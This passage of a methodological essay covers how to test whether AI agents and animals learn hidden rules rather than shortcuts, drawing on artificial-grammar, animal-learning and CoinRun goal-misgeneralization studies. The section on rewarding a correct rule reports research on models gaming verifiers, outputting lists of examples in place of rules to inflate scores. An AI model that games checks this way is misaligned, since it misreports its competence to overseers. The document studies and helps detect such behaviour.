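The scoring can also make steady improvement look like a sudden jump. A diagnostic case in CLR-BENCH, for example, counts as solved only if all nine judgments are correct. If errors are independent, an agent that improves from 80% to 95% accuracy on single judgments goes from solving 13% of such cases to 63%. Plotting accuracy on individual judgments would show the steady improvement.

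Averaging across agents can make sudden learning look gradual. If twenty agents each jump from 25% to 100% at different times, their average rises smoothly even though none of them learned gradually. Plotting each agent separately avoids this. Lining up the curves at the start of each agent's run of ten correct moves isn't a reliable fix, because even an agent moving at random would look perfect during such a run. Only the moves after the run are fair evidence. AdaExploreBench can safely line up its curves at the rule change because the agents' answers didn't affect when the rule changed.

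Higher scores during practice can also be mistaken for faster learning. The research group Epoch AI had agents play the card game Earthborne Rangers repeatedly. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, but they were ahead from the start, and Epoch AI saw no evidence that they learned better during play.

An experimenter can investigate a jump directly by saving copies of the AI agent from before and after it, then giving both copies the same diagnostic cases without feedback. If the agent discovered the hidden rule in between, the later copy should do much better. If it discovered "starts with a", the later copy will confidently accept abb and reject baa.

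## Deciding what to reward

An agent that works for a reward tends to learn the easiest way to earn it. The reward may be a signal that adjusts the agent's weights in training, or a score that the agent reads and tries to raise. Either way, the agent has a reason to learn the hidden rule only if knowing it earns more than an easier method would. Qiu and colleagues tried to arrange this with "rewarded practice", but the agents responded with a longer list.

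The table gives five ways to reward an agent in the bucket game.

| Reward for | Example | What an agent can do without the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | A point for each cleared board | Try every bucket in turn |
| A correct rule | Points for a statement that sorts every piece seen so far | List the pieces and their buckets |
| Few actions | More points for clearing a board in fewer moves | Follow a rival rule that works on those boards |
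| Predictions | Points for forecasting whether a bucket will accept a piece | Remember what happened to similar pieces |
| Nothing | No points until a later test, as in WorldTest | Explore very little, since nothing depends on it yet |

### Rewards for outcomes

Even a learner that knows the rule may stop using it if an easier strategy brings as much reward. In *Bumblebees Learn a Relational Rule but Switch to a Win-Stay/Lose-Switch Heuristic* (2020), MaBouDi, Solvi and Chittka gave 18 bumblebees six discs on each visit, three with a larger shape and three with a smaller one. For ten bees, the discs with the larger shape had sugar water and the others had a bitter liquid, and for the other eight bees this was reversed. The shapes, colours and sizes changed between visits, so a bee had to learn to compare sizes.

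Over 30 visits, the bees' share of correct choices rose to 70%. But a bee's first choice on each visit, the only one it made before tasting anything, was right 72% of the time in the middle ten visits and 54% in the last ten, no better than chance. Second choices improved to 73%. The bees had apparently started to land on any disc, then stay with that size if it was sweet and switch if it was bitter. In later tests without sugar they still chose by relative size, so they hadn't forgotten the rule. A bee could drink until it was full, so one bad landing presumably made little difference. An experimenter who wants the learner to keep using the rule should reward only the first choice.

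Rewarding outcomes may also make people worse at finding rules, though the evidence conflicts. In *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, Schwartz (1982) had students press two keys four times each and rewarded any of the seventy possible orders, but the students settled into repeating themselves. Students who had earned these rewards later had more trouble discovering a rule, while students who had to look for a rule from the start didn't fall into repetition. Steele, Hayes and Brownstein (1990) found no such harm in a similar experiment. Students whose earlier reward had depended on their key presses, students whose reward had not, and newcomers all solved the same number of problems in the same number of trials. An experimenter can settle the question for an AI agent on a particular task by rewarding some copies and not others.

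Correct outcomes are also weak evidence that the agent has learned the whole rule. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), the task is to apply a written policy with several rules. With one rule missing, the policy still gives the right decision in about 90% of the 124,416 possible cases. Checking the decision doesn't help to judge the accompanying explanation either. When the researchers used outcomes alone to choose between a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one, they chose wrongly 50.4% of the time.

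### Rewards for a correct rule

An experimenter could instead ask for the rule and reward only a correct one, but correctness is hard to check. The same rule can be written in many ways, so the verifier, the program that checks the answers, usually ignores the wording and tests whether the answer gives the right results on the examples. A list of the examples with their results also passes this test. Such a list is a reward shortcut, an output that earns the reward without containing the rule.

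Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found language models doing this in logic puzzles about trains. In each puzzle, the model gets a description of some trains and their cars, along with the direction each train goes, and must give a minimal rule that explains the pattern. In the simplest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. A good answer is that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model taking the reward shortcut just repeats that train0 goes east and train1 goes west.

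Helff and colleagues tell the two apart with a method called Isomorphic Perturbation Testing, which applies the model's existing answer to a copy of the puzzle with the trains renamed, so that train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2. The cars also get new names but keep their colours and other features. The red-car rule still sorts the trains correctly, but the list fails because it refers to trains that no longer exist. The researchers count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. Their online tool, *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, runs both checks on one answer at a time.

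Some of the lists were obvious, such as GPT-5 mini's answer to one puzzle, which named train0 to train9 one after another. GPT-5 wrote a list in the form of a rule, in which a train goes east if it has car0_1 or one of several other named cars, up to car10_1. A reader might take this for a real rule, but it also fails the renaming test.

The benchmark has 1,000 puzzles in four tiers of difficulty. The table shows the models that produced shortcuts, along with two versions that produced none.

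| Model | Shortcuts in the 500 easier puzzles | Shortcuts in the 500 harder puzzles | Real rules in the hardest 250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 44% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 23% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 37 | 331 | 3% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0 | 0 | 2% |

More than nine in ten shortcuts came in the harder half, which suggests that models fall back on listing trains when they can't find the rule. GPT-5 mini produced more shortcuts when it reasoned for longer, but it also found far more real rules, so not all the extra reasoning went into gaming the verifier. Shortcuts can greatly inflate scores. In the hardest tier, GPT-5 nano found the rule in 3% of puzzles and listed trains in another 74%. The ordinary check would have given it about 77%, well ahead of GPT-5's 50%.

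Helff and colleagues blame the shortcuts on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a verifier's verdict on each answer serves as the reward. The eight models that they classify as trained without it produced no shortcuts. Olmo 3.1, which had more of this training than Olmo 3, produced a few, but the other two Olmo models also had this training and produced none. The researchers also had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

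Their training experiment is better evidence of a cause. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on the train puzzles for about 500 steps. They rewarded one copy using the ordinary verifier and the other using the verifier with renamed trains, and kept everything else the same. They scored both copies with both verifiers throughout. For the copy rewarded by the ordinary verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its ordinary score kept climbing while its renamed score levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale that goes up to 10. The copy rewarded by the verifier with renamed trains never developed such a gap.

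These results come from one kind of puzzle, and the researchers don't know how far they apply to other kinds of reasoning. The researchers could see only the GPT-5 models' outputs, so they can't tell whether those models deliberately chose to list the trains. The training experiment used one small model and one run with each verifier.

The renaming test also catches an answer only if it depends on names. In the two-train example, "a train goes east if it has no blue car" passes both checks, although it is a rival rule. A list that described each train by its features would also pass. Ruling out these answers requires testing them on new trains.

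A faulty verifier doesn't always teach a model to exploit it. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models on 250 programming tasks. Some copies were rewarded for passing each task's original tests, about three per task, and others for passing about a hundred extra tests. Some wrong programs passed the original tests, which raised the measured reward by 8.4 points. But after 400 steps, the two versions of the main model differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. The wrong programs' share of the reward didn't grow, and the models had been writing the same ones before training. There may have been no general trick to learn, because each wrong program passed the tests for only one task, whereas listing the examples works on every train puzzle. The result might be different with larger models or longer training.

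Scoring practice answers with a stricter check that has no effect on the reward is therefore worthwhile, because it lets researchers see when the reward begins to diverge from real performance. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* both use such a check.

### Rewards for few actions

An agent that tries everything will eventually get through many games without understanding them. ARC-AGI-3 therefore counts its actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* describes the measure, Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. If a typical person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent scores

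min(1.15, (h/a)²)

If a person takes 20 actions to complete a level, an agent that takes 40 scores (20/40)², or 0.25, and one that takes 200 scores 0.01. An unfinished level scores zero. The human count, h, is the median number of actions among people who completed the level the first time they played the game, or the higher of the two middle values if the number of people is even. Only moves in the game count as actions, so longer reasoning doesn't lower an agent's score.

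The cap of 1.15 stops one very fast level from dominating the total. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the benchmark's technical report, puts the cap inside the square in its formula, which would allow scores up to 1.32. According to *VISTA* (2026), the official scorer applies the cap after squaring, so an agent gets the maximum if it needs about 7% fewer actions than the median person.

The technical report justifies this score on the grounds that it penalises brute-force search and allows a direct comparison with people. The ratio of human to agent actions is squared because an agent that needed twice as many actions as a human would otherwise still get half marks. To save money, ARC Prize stops an agent after five times the human count. This has little effect on the agent's score, since it could earn at most 0.04 by then.

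*DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) does not reward players for using fewer actions. It tests whether a player sets up informative situations that don't lead directly to the goal, and an efficiency score would discourage those experiments. The games limit the number of steps but don't penalise exploration within the limit, and many have a sandbox with a separate, much larger allowance. Step counts would also have done little to distinguish people from Gemini 3.1 Pro on the levels both completed, where people took 49 steps on average and the model took 46.

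This objection matters most when the experimenter wants to know whether the agent has learned the whole rule. In the bucket game with alternating buckets, an agent that knows only half of what the rule allows still gets the best possible efficiency score. To discover the rest, it would have to make moves it doesn't need.

RHAE penalizes exploration less than it seems to. The human players were exploring too, so an agent loses points only if it needs more actions than they did. Later levels also count for more. In a game with five levels, level 1 has a weight of 1/15 and level 5 a weight of 5/15. Suppose an agent could finish a level in 20 actions, the same as a person, but uses five more to test its theory. Its score for that level falls from 1 to 0.64, which lowers the game score by at most 2.4 percentage points on level 1 and at most 12 points on level 5. The agent can therefore experiment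 early, when it has the most to learn, without losing much of its score.

How much an agent can explore without losing points depends on the reference count. In WITNESS, Ning and colleagues use the average for successful human players who didn't know the rule, including their failed attempts. They also report a version based on the shortest possible solution, where every exploratory move lowers the score. ARC Prize originally compared agents with the second-best human player. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that, on at least one level, an early choice that players had no way to judge could rule out the shortest route. One lucky player could then set a standard that others couldn't reach, so ARC Prize switched to the median.

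The median has since become too easy for the best agents to beat. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and scored 99.9% with one of two harnesses. Ranking agents at this level would require a stricter reference, such as the shortest solution. Experimenters who separate exploration from testing can avoid much of the dispute by counting actions only in the test.

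### Rewards for predictions

Suppose an agent in the string game thinks there is a 70% chance that the environment will accept abb. If it earns a point for the right verdict, it should say "accept", and so should an agent that is certain abb will be accepted. The experimenter learns more by asking for a probability, but then has to score it so that the agent expects the highest score when it reports the probability it believes.

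The Brier loss does this. If the agent states a probability q, its loss is (q − x)², where x is 1 if the environment accepts the string and 0 if it rejects it. Lower is better. An agent whose real belief is p expects a loss of

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The agent can change only the last term, which is zero when it states what it believes. If it believes 70%, it expects to lose 0.21 by saying 70%, 0.25 by saying 50%, and 0.30 by saying 100%. A score is called proper if honesty gives the best expected result. Many natural-looking scores are not proper. If the loss were the distance between q and x, the same agent would expect to lose 0.42 by being honest and 0.30 by saying 100%, so it would do better to exaggerate.

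Reporting honest confidence gives the lowest loss only on average. If the 70% belief is accurate, claiming certainty has a 70% chance of giving the lower loss on a single prediction. Over ten independent predictions with the same odds, it still has about a 15% chance of giving the lower total loss. An agent that sees only a few scores may therefore learn to overstate its confidence.

Probabilities also help diagnose what the agent has learned. An agent that has seen only aaa, aba, bab and bbb, and has settled on "starts with a", will be certain that the environment accepts abb. The environment rejects it, so the agent's loss is 1. An agent that allows for other rules that fit the examples might give abb a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.25.

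The experimenter should choose the cases the agent predicts. If the agent chooses them, it can keep forecasting the result of aaa and incur no loss, so a low loss is little evidence that it has learned the rule.

### Test trials that do not teach

An experimenter can freeze an AI agent so that it doesn't learn during the test. Animals keep learning, so psychologists usually give them either no reward on test trials or the same reward for every answer, to keep the test from becoming more practice.

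Fuss, Bleckmann and Schluessel (2014), in *The brain creates illusions not just for us*, used unrewarded trials to test whether sharks see optical illusions. They scattered up to two test trials among the ten ordinary ones in each session. They also left at least two of the ordinary trials unrewarded, so that the sharks couldn't recognise a test by the missing food and stop taking part.

Other animals do stop responding when they aren't rewarded. Pusch, Packheiser and colleagues (2022), in *Digital embryos*, trained eight pigeons to sort computer-generated shapes into two classes. When the researchers showed them new shapes without a reward, four refused to peck. A likely reason, given in *Number-Based Visual Generalisation in the Honeybee*, is that a bee that chooses correctly and finds no food has much the same experience as one that chose wrongly. Missing rewards can also undo the training.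 In a pilot for Ricci-Bonot, Duncan and colleagues' *Same-different learning of odour stimuli in dogs* (2026), three dogs lost the response they had learned, and one never regained it well enough to continue.

Giving food for any answer keeps the animal working without telling it which answer is right. Levenson, Krupinski and colleagues (*Pigeons (Columba livia) as Trainable Observers*, 2015) used this method after training pigeons to tell images of cancerous breast tissue from benign ones. The birds also did well on new tissue images. On a harder task, judging masses in mammograms, they learned the training images but failed on new ones, so the method can expose memorisation. Pusch and colleagues switched to it after their pigeons stopped pecking. All eight birds then responded, and they sorted 91% of the new shapes correctly. The four that had also pecked without a reward did about equally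 well with and without one.

An animal that earns food whatever it does has less reason to pay attention. As a safeguard, Ricci-Bonot and colleagues counted a dog's test answers only if the dog got at least 70% of the ordinary trials in the same session right. They also showed each new pair of smells only once, to limit what the dog could learn from the food.

A reward can also change the answers if it favours one of them. In *By your side*, a study of pigs, the researchers rewarded one group for approaching on ambiguous test trials, to avoid frustrating animals that expected food. That group approached very often on all the ambiguous trials. The pigs may have learned that approaching was always rewarded, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they understood the signals.

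Some researchers reward right answers during the test and check afterwards for learning. *Fragment-Based Learning of Visual Object Categories in Non-Human Primates* did this with monkeys that had to recognise objects from fragments. Their accuracy was above chance from the start and stayed level, which is evidence against gradual learning during the test. But each point on the accuracy curve averages 120 trials per animal, so learning in the first few dozen trials might not show.

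An experimenter who can't stop an AI agent from learning during the test must also choose how to respond to its answers. Replying "accepted" every time would teach the agent that the environment accepts everything. A neutral reply such as "answer recorded" avoids this, and using it on some practice cases too makes it harder for the agent to tell when the test has begun. Fuss and colleagues did the same with animals by withholding food on some practice trials.

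## Testing on new cases where a shortcut gives the wrong answer

Testing an agent on new cases can show whether it has only memorized earlier ones, but most new cases can't show whether it has learned the intended rule or a different one that usually gives the same answer. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the game CoinRun to measure how well agents handle levels they haven't seen. Software can generate any number of new levels, but the coin is at the far right in all of them, so an agent that runs to the right does as well as one that looks for the coin. To tell the two apart, the experimenter needs diagnostic cases, in which the two rules lead to different results.

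### Thirty-two new strings

Suppose an agent has practised the string game with three-letter strings, and the test uses five-letter ones. There are 32 of these, and the environment accepts the 16 with at least three a's. An agent that has learned "starts with a" gets 22 of the 32 right, because 11 of the 16 strings that start with a have at least three a's, and 11 of the 16 that start with b don't. This agent will score about 69% on a random selection of new strings, and an experimenter who expects 50% from guessing may conclude that it has partly learned the rule.

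The agent is wrong on ten strings. It rejects baaaa, baaab, baaba, babaa and bbaaa, which the environment accepts, and it accepts abbbb, abbba, abbab, ababb and aabbb, which the environment rejects. It scores zero on a test made of these ten. An agent that guesses would get all ten wrong only once in 1,024 tests on average, so the score is strong evidence that this agent is not guessing.

But the shortcut "ends with a" gives the right answer on eight of the same ten strings, failing only on baaab and abbba. If the experimenter had considered only shortcuts based on the first letter, an agent that looks only at the last letter would score 80%.

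A better test set includes every string on which at least one of the two rivals fails. Each fails on ten and they share two, so there are 18. Each rival is right on the eight strings where only the other fails, so it scores 44%. The rivals "starts and ends with a" and "starts or ends with a" also get eight right. "At least two a's", which fits every three-letter string, still gets 11 of the 18. It fails on strings with exactly two a's, and three of those, baabb, babab and bbaab, are missing from the set. Adding them makes 21 strings, and all five rivals then get 11 right, or 52%, about the same as guessing.

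All five rivals give the same answer as the hidden rule on the remaining 11 strings, so these strings can't show which rule the agent has learned. A few are still worth keeping in the test, because an agent that fails them too probably has some other problem, such as misreading the instructions.

Most environments have too many cases to list. A program can still generate a large number, apply the hidden rule and each rival rule to all of them, and pick a set on which no rival rule gives the right answer much more often than chance.

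### What people learned from artificial grammars

Psychologists argued for decades over experiments that had almost no diagnostic cases. In 1967, Arthur Reber reported that people could learn the rules of an artificial grammar without being aware of them. Such a grammar is a diagram of points joined by arrows. Each arrow is labelled with a letter, and any route from the entrance to the exit spells a grammatical string. One grammar that Reber and others used in later experiments has the letters M, R, T, V and X, and it produces MTTVRX and VXM but not MVRTR.

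In a typical experiment, people study some grammatical strings and then judge new ones, about half of which break the rules. Most people do better than chance but can't say what the rules are. Reber concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the structure of the grammar.

Other kinds of knowledge could produce the same judgments. Lee Brooks proposed that people compare each new string with particular strings they remember. Dulany, Carlson and Dewey argued in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment* (1984) that people use many small conscious rules, each only partly correct. They had people mark the part of each string that made it right or wrong, and these marks predicted the judgments well.

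Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, tested an even simpler explanation, that people remember which letters they have seen side by side. They had 59 students study 20 grammatical strings for ten minutes. Another 30 students studied only a list of letter pairs, such as VX and TT, each appearing about as often as it did in the strings. Some of the test strings were wrong only because of their first letter, which the second group had no way of knowing. On all the others, the students who had studied whole strings scored 59.3% and those who had studied only pairs scored 61.0%. Anything the first group had learned about the grammar beyond its pairs didn't help them on these strings.

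The test could hardly distinguish people who knew the grammar from people who knew only its permitted first letters and pairs. Of its 50 different strings, only VRRRM breaks the grammar while starting with a permitted letter and containing only permitted pairs. Someone who knew all the permitted first letters and pairs, but nothing else about the grammar, would have scored 98%.

Perruchet and Pacteau then built a test with three sets of 24 strings. Strings in the first set contained only permitted pairs, but at least one was in the wrong position. VRX, for example, is ungrammatical because VR can't come at the start. Strings in the second set contained a pair that the grammar never produces, such as the XX in VXX, and strings in the third were grammatical. The score was the percentage of ungrammatical strings that people rejected minus the percentage of grammatical strings that they rejected,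 so zero means no ability to tell them apart. People who had studied whole strings scored 19.6 on the impossible pairs and only 7.0 on the misplaced ones. They still did reliably better on the misplaced pairs than people who had studied random strings, so they had learned something about position, mostly about how strings begin.

### Separating the rule from what looks familiar

Strings that follow a grammar also tend to look more like the studied ones. Knowlton and Squire (1996), in *Artificial Grammar Learning Depends on Implicit Acquisition*, removed this connection from their test strings. For each string, they averaged how often its two-letter and three-letter fragments had appeared in the 23 studied strings. They then chose eight grammatical and eight ungrammatical strings with familiar fragments, and eight of each with unfamiliar fragments, so that average familiarity was nearly the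 same for grammatical strings (7.2) and ungrammatical ones (7.0). The table shows how often 18 people accepted each kind.

| | Familiar fragments | Unfamiliar fragments |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 64.6% | 62.5% |
| Ungrammatical | 54.9% | 28.1% |

An ordinary test mostly compares grammatical strings that look familiar with ungrammatical ones that don't. People were right about those 68% of the time. They were right only 54% of the time on the diagnostic cases, which are grammatical strings that look unfamiliar and ungrammatical ones that look familiar, because familiarity points to the wrong answer there. Familiarity can't explain everything, though, since people still accepted grammatical strings more than twice as often as ungrammatical ones when the strings' fragments were unfamiliar.

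Knowlton and Squire also tested 11 patients with amnesia, whose judgments followed the same pattern. In a second experiment, nine of these patients were worse than other people at recognising which fragments they had seen. This is evidence against Perruchet and Pacteau's view that the judgments depend on conscious memory of fragments, though people may still use fragments without remembering them.

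A balanced design removes only the surface regularities that the researchers measured. Knowlton and Squire acknowledge that fragments of more than three letters, or especially noticeable ones, might still have been associated with grammatical strings. They therefore changed the letters between study and test, much as Helff and colleagues later renamed the trains in their puzzles. People still did better than chance, though not as well as with the original letters. This result isn't conclusive either, because a string in new letters can have the same pattern of repeated letters as one the person remembers.

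What people learn also depends on how they practise. In *Similarity Effects in Artificial Grammar Learning*, Johnstone and Shanks gave two groups the same practice strings and the same test. One group memorised the strings, while the other tested hypotheses about the rules. The hypothesis testers' judgments depended on whether a string was grammatical and not on its similarity to the practice strings, whereas the memorisers' judgments depended on the similarity of fragments and not on grammar.

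This seems to conflict with Knowlton and Squire, whose participants also practised by reproducing strings from memory but were sensitive to the grammar. However, the two studies used different kinds of grammar. In Johnstone and Shanks's, letters in the first half of a string determine letters in the second half, so neighbouring letters reveal little. Knowlton and Squire's grammar may have offered clues that their fragment count missed. *Comparing feedforward and recurrent neural network architectures with human behavior* (2020) says the basis of people's judgments is still disputed. It adds that tests of computer models on such grammars sometimes used many of the same strings in training and testing, in which case a good score may reflect memory alone.

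### Moving the coin

CoinRun had no test cases where a shortcut would give the wrong answer until Langosco and colleagues added some by moving the coin. Their agents mostly ran past it.

Even then, a raw score would have been misleading. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study with the same set-up, an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The coin often lies on the way to the end of the level, so an agent can pick it up without looking for it. The trained agent may have scored slightly higher because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. To find the right score for comparison, Langosco and colleagues calculated how often an agent would touch the coin if the coin were invisible. In other environments, an experimenter can likewise calculate what each rival rule would score on the test.

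The type of failure matters too. An agent that falls into lava has missed the coin, but we can infer little from that about what it was trying to do. Langosco and colleagues therefore count levels in which the agent dies or gets stuck separately from those in which it reaches the end without the coin. Only the second kind of failure is expected from an agent that has learned to run to the right.

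Failing a diagnostic case is evidence that the agent hasn't learned the hidden rule, but several other rules can still explain its behavior. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the end of the level, so the agent might have learned to go to the wall rather than to go right. The researchers distinguished between these two explanations by letting the agent pass through the wall. It reached the wall 114 times and kept going right every time.

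A diagnostic case also needs a right answer. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, excluding runs in which the red line blocked the way, so it went by colour more than by shape. But choosing the gem was a mistake only if the experimenter wanted the agent to seek lines of any colour, and nothing in training had indicated that.

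Changing a proportion is sometimes enough to create a diagnostic case. Langosco and colleagues also rewarded an agent for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

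Diagnostic cases can change what the agent learns even if they appear only rarely during practice. Langosco and colleagues' agents went for the coin much more reliably in the test when it had been placed randomly in just 2% of the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for an agent to find it anywhere. In a maze, however, an agent trained with its goal near the upper right corner kept relying on that location until the area where the goal could appear in training was quite large. A report on such an experiment should therefore state how many practice cases could have ruled out each rival rule, because learning the rule from ambiguous examples is harder than learning it from examples that rule out the rivals.

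More recent work has tried to find the revealing cases automatically. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* compared two ways of choosing training levels in small grid worlds. Agents trained on randomly chosen levels pursued the wrong goal. Choosing levels with high regret, where the agent's score falls furthest below the best possible one, worked better, though not in every case. This is probably because levels on which the rival rule fails have high regret even if they are rare, so the method keeps selecting them. A similar search could help an experimenter find diagnostic cases. The newer benchmarks mostly build them in, as CLR-BENCH does with founders that practice never reveals and AutumnBench does by changing the environment before the test.

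### Missing members and admitting non-members

An agent can go wrong by rejecting new cases that fit the rule or by accepting cases that don't. An overall score combines these errors and can hide which one the agent is making. For instance, the five rivals in the string game each get 22 of the 32 five-letter strings right.

| Rival rule | Accepted strings it misses (of 16) | Rejected strings it admits (of 16) |
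|---|---|---|
| Starts with a | 5 | 5 |
| Ends with a | 5 | 5 |
| Starts and ends with a | 9 | 1 |
| Starts or ends with a | 1 | 9 |
| At least two a's | 0 | 10 |

The two error rates distinguish rules that are too narrow from rules that are too broad. An exception list is an extremely narrow rule. If it contains only three-letter strings and the agent rejects everything else, the agent misses all 16 acceptable strings and accepts none of the others, scoring 50% overall. CLR-BENCH found a similar pattern in Luna's list-keeping agents, which missed most of the new members.

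In Knowlton and Squire's experiment, familiar fragments led people to accept more ungrammatical strings but hardly changed how often they rejected grammatical ones. People accepted 54.9% of the ungrammatical strings with familiar fragments, compared with 28.1% of those with unfamiliar ones. They rejected 35.4% of the grammatical strings with familiar fragments and 37.5% of those with unfamiliar ones. The overall score combines both kinds of error, so it would not have shown that familiarity affected only one of them.

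Overall scores are even less reliable when the test contains more of one kind of case than the other. In Perruchet and Pacteau's second test, 48 of the 72 strings were ungrammatical, so a person who rejected everything would have been right 67% of the time. Their difference score avoids this problem. It can be written as

D = P(reject | non-member) − P(reject | member)

where each P is the share of that kind of case that the learner rejects. Someone who rejects everything gets 100% − 100%, or zero, and so on average does someone who rejects strings at random at any fixed rate. But D is still a single number, and all five rivals in the table have the same D of 37.5 percentage points. The experimenter should therefore report both error rates, whatever else is in the summary.

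### How many cases and how many rules

Suppose an agent gets nine of ten diagnostic cases right, where each answer is either "accept" or "reject". An agent that guesses has 1,024 equally likely sequences of right and wrong answers. Ten of these have exactly one mistake and one has none, so the chance of getting nine or more right is

(10 + 1) / 1,024 = 1.1%

This calculation rules out guessing but not a rival rule. It also assumes that an agent that has learned nothing is right half the time. In Dulany and colleagues' experiment, people who had never studied a grammatical string did significantly better than 50%, presumably because some strings looked more plausible to them. If an agent would be right 60% of the time without learning, its chance of getting nine or more right rises to 4.6%. The frozen agent's score is therefore a better baseline than 50%.

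Comparing trained and untrained groups can still mislead. In *The use of control groups in artificial grammar learning*, Rolf Reber and Perruchet (2003) found that features such as repeated letters influenced the judgments of untrained people but not those of people who had studied the grammar. The difference between the two groups' scores then reflects more than learning. Perruchet and Pacteau's control group had studied strings of the same letters in random order, which gave it similar experience of the task. The equivalent for an AI agent is a second copy that practises on the same cases with randomly shuffled verdicts.

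Ten cases are also too few to reliably pass an agent that knows the rule but sometimes makes mistakes. If it applies the rule correctly 90% of the time, it has only a 74% chance of getting nine or more right. With the 21 diagnostic strings and a pass mark of 16, its chance of passing is 99%, while a guesser's is 1.3%. The five rivals always get 11 right, so they never pass.

Testing an agent on more cases of the same rule reveals little about whether it can learn hidden rules in general. Suppose an agent is tested on ten rules, with 20 cases each. It learns six rules perfectly and guesses on the other four, getting half of those cases right, so its overall score is 80%. The 200 answers aren't independent, because an agent that has learned a rule gets all 20 of that rule's cases right. The confidence interval should therefore be calculated from the ten rule scores, six of 100% and four of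 50%, which give a 95% interval from about 62% to 98%. Treating the answers as independent would give a misleadingly narrow interval, from about 74% to 86%. The experimenter could narrow the correct interval by testing more rules, but even a thousand cases per rule would barely help.

For a claim about many rules, the sample size is the number of rules tested. The same reasoning applies to CLR-BENCH, whose 400 test inputs come from only 20 chains of related rules. For a claim about a single rule, several copies of the agent need to practice separately, since one copy may find the rule by luck and another may not. Most of the grammar experiments could support only this narrower kind of claim. Perruchet and Pacteau tested 264 students, which is plenty for a conclusion about people, but all of them worked with the same grammar.

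Counting rules also makes it easy to compare an agent with its frozen copy. The experimenter gives both the same cases and notes which does better on each rule. If practice made no difference and there are no ties, each is equally likely to do better on any given rule. By the same arithmetic as before, the practised agent would then do better on at least nine of ten rules only 1.1% of the time.

An experimenter who tests many rules and reports each success separately has to allow for luck. With 80 rules, ten cases each and a pass mark of nine, an agent that guesses every answer has a 58% chance of passing for at least one rule. As with the ignorance check, the experimenter can address this by retesting the rules the agent passed on new cases.

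## Asking the agent to state the rule and watching how it experiments

A test shows only how the agent handles the cases in it. If the agent also states its rule, the experimenter can compare it directly with the hidden rule and work out what it implies for every case outside the test. The cases an agent chooses to try while it is still learning also show whether it is looking for mistakes in its own theory.

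### A rule written as a program

Zeng and colleagues' Schema harness has the agent write its theory as a program. They describe a level of DiG-bench that happens to use the same rule as the string game, accepting strings with more a's than b's. The agent, running GPT-6 Astra, could try any strings made of a, b, c and d before a quiz on eight strings, and it tried twelve.

| Rule in the agent's program | Strings it tried next | Result |
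|---|---|---|
| None yet | a (accepted) | The rule may involve a |
| Ends in a | b, c, d, ab, ba (all rejected) | ba ends in a, so this rule is wrong |
| Starts and ends in a | aa, aba, ac (all accepted) | ac ends in c, so this rule is wrong |
| More a's than b's | baa, cad (accepted), abba (rejected) | All three fit |

The agent then got all eight quiz strings right. It had already tried one of them, a, but by guessing it would get the other seven right only once in 128 quizzes. However, the rival rule "more a's than b's, and at most one b" also fits all twelve practice strings and all eight quiz strings, because none of the accepted ones has more than one b. The agent's answers are therefore consistent with both rules, but its program only compares the number of a's with the number of b's, so it accepts aaabb, which the rival rule rejects.

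In Schema, the program P takes its own internal state z, the current observation o and an action a, and predicts the next observation:

(ôₜ₊₁, zₜ₊₁) = P(zₜ, oₜ, aₜ)

The harness replays the recorded interactions through the program and lists every wrong prediction, and the agent uses this list to revise the program. The agent can also use the program to search for actions that would reach a goal or set up an experiment. When the agent carries out a plan, the harness stops it at the first wrong prediction.

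After the twelve strings, the program reproduced all 107 interactions that the harness could check, including those from earlier levels. This check catches revisions that explain the newest result but contradict an older one. Passing it doesn't show that the agent has found the rule, because an exception list would pass too. The experimenter still has to read the program or run it on new cases.

### Scoring a stated rule

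The strictest way to score a stated rule is to write it and the hidden rule in the same formal language and check whether they are equivalent. *Playing ZendoWorld* (2026) does this for a game in which agents build scenes from coloured blocks, wedges and pyramids. Its software converts both rules to a standard form and compares them, so a nearly correct rule gets no credit.

However, two of its four types of agent state their rules in English, and a language model has to translate these first. If the software can't turn a rule into a valid program, a language model judges the rule directly, which happened for 1.8 to 6.3% of guesses, depending on the type of agent. The researchers checked the games by hand and found a few errors. The system had accepted a wrong rule and mistranslated some correct ones. They corrected the affected games before the analysis.

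A program that compares only the written form of rules may also treat equivalent rules as different. For example, "exactly seven pieces" and "at least seven pieces" accept the same scenes because a scene has at most seven pieces.

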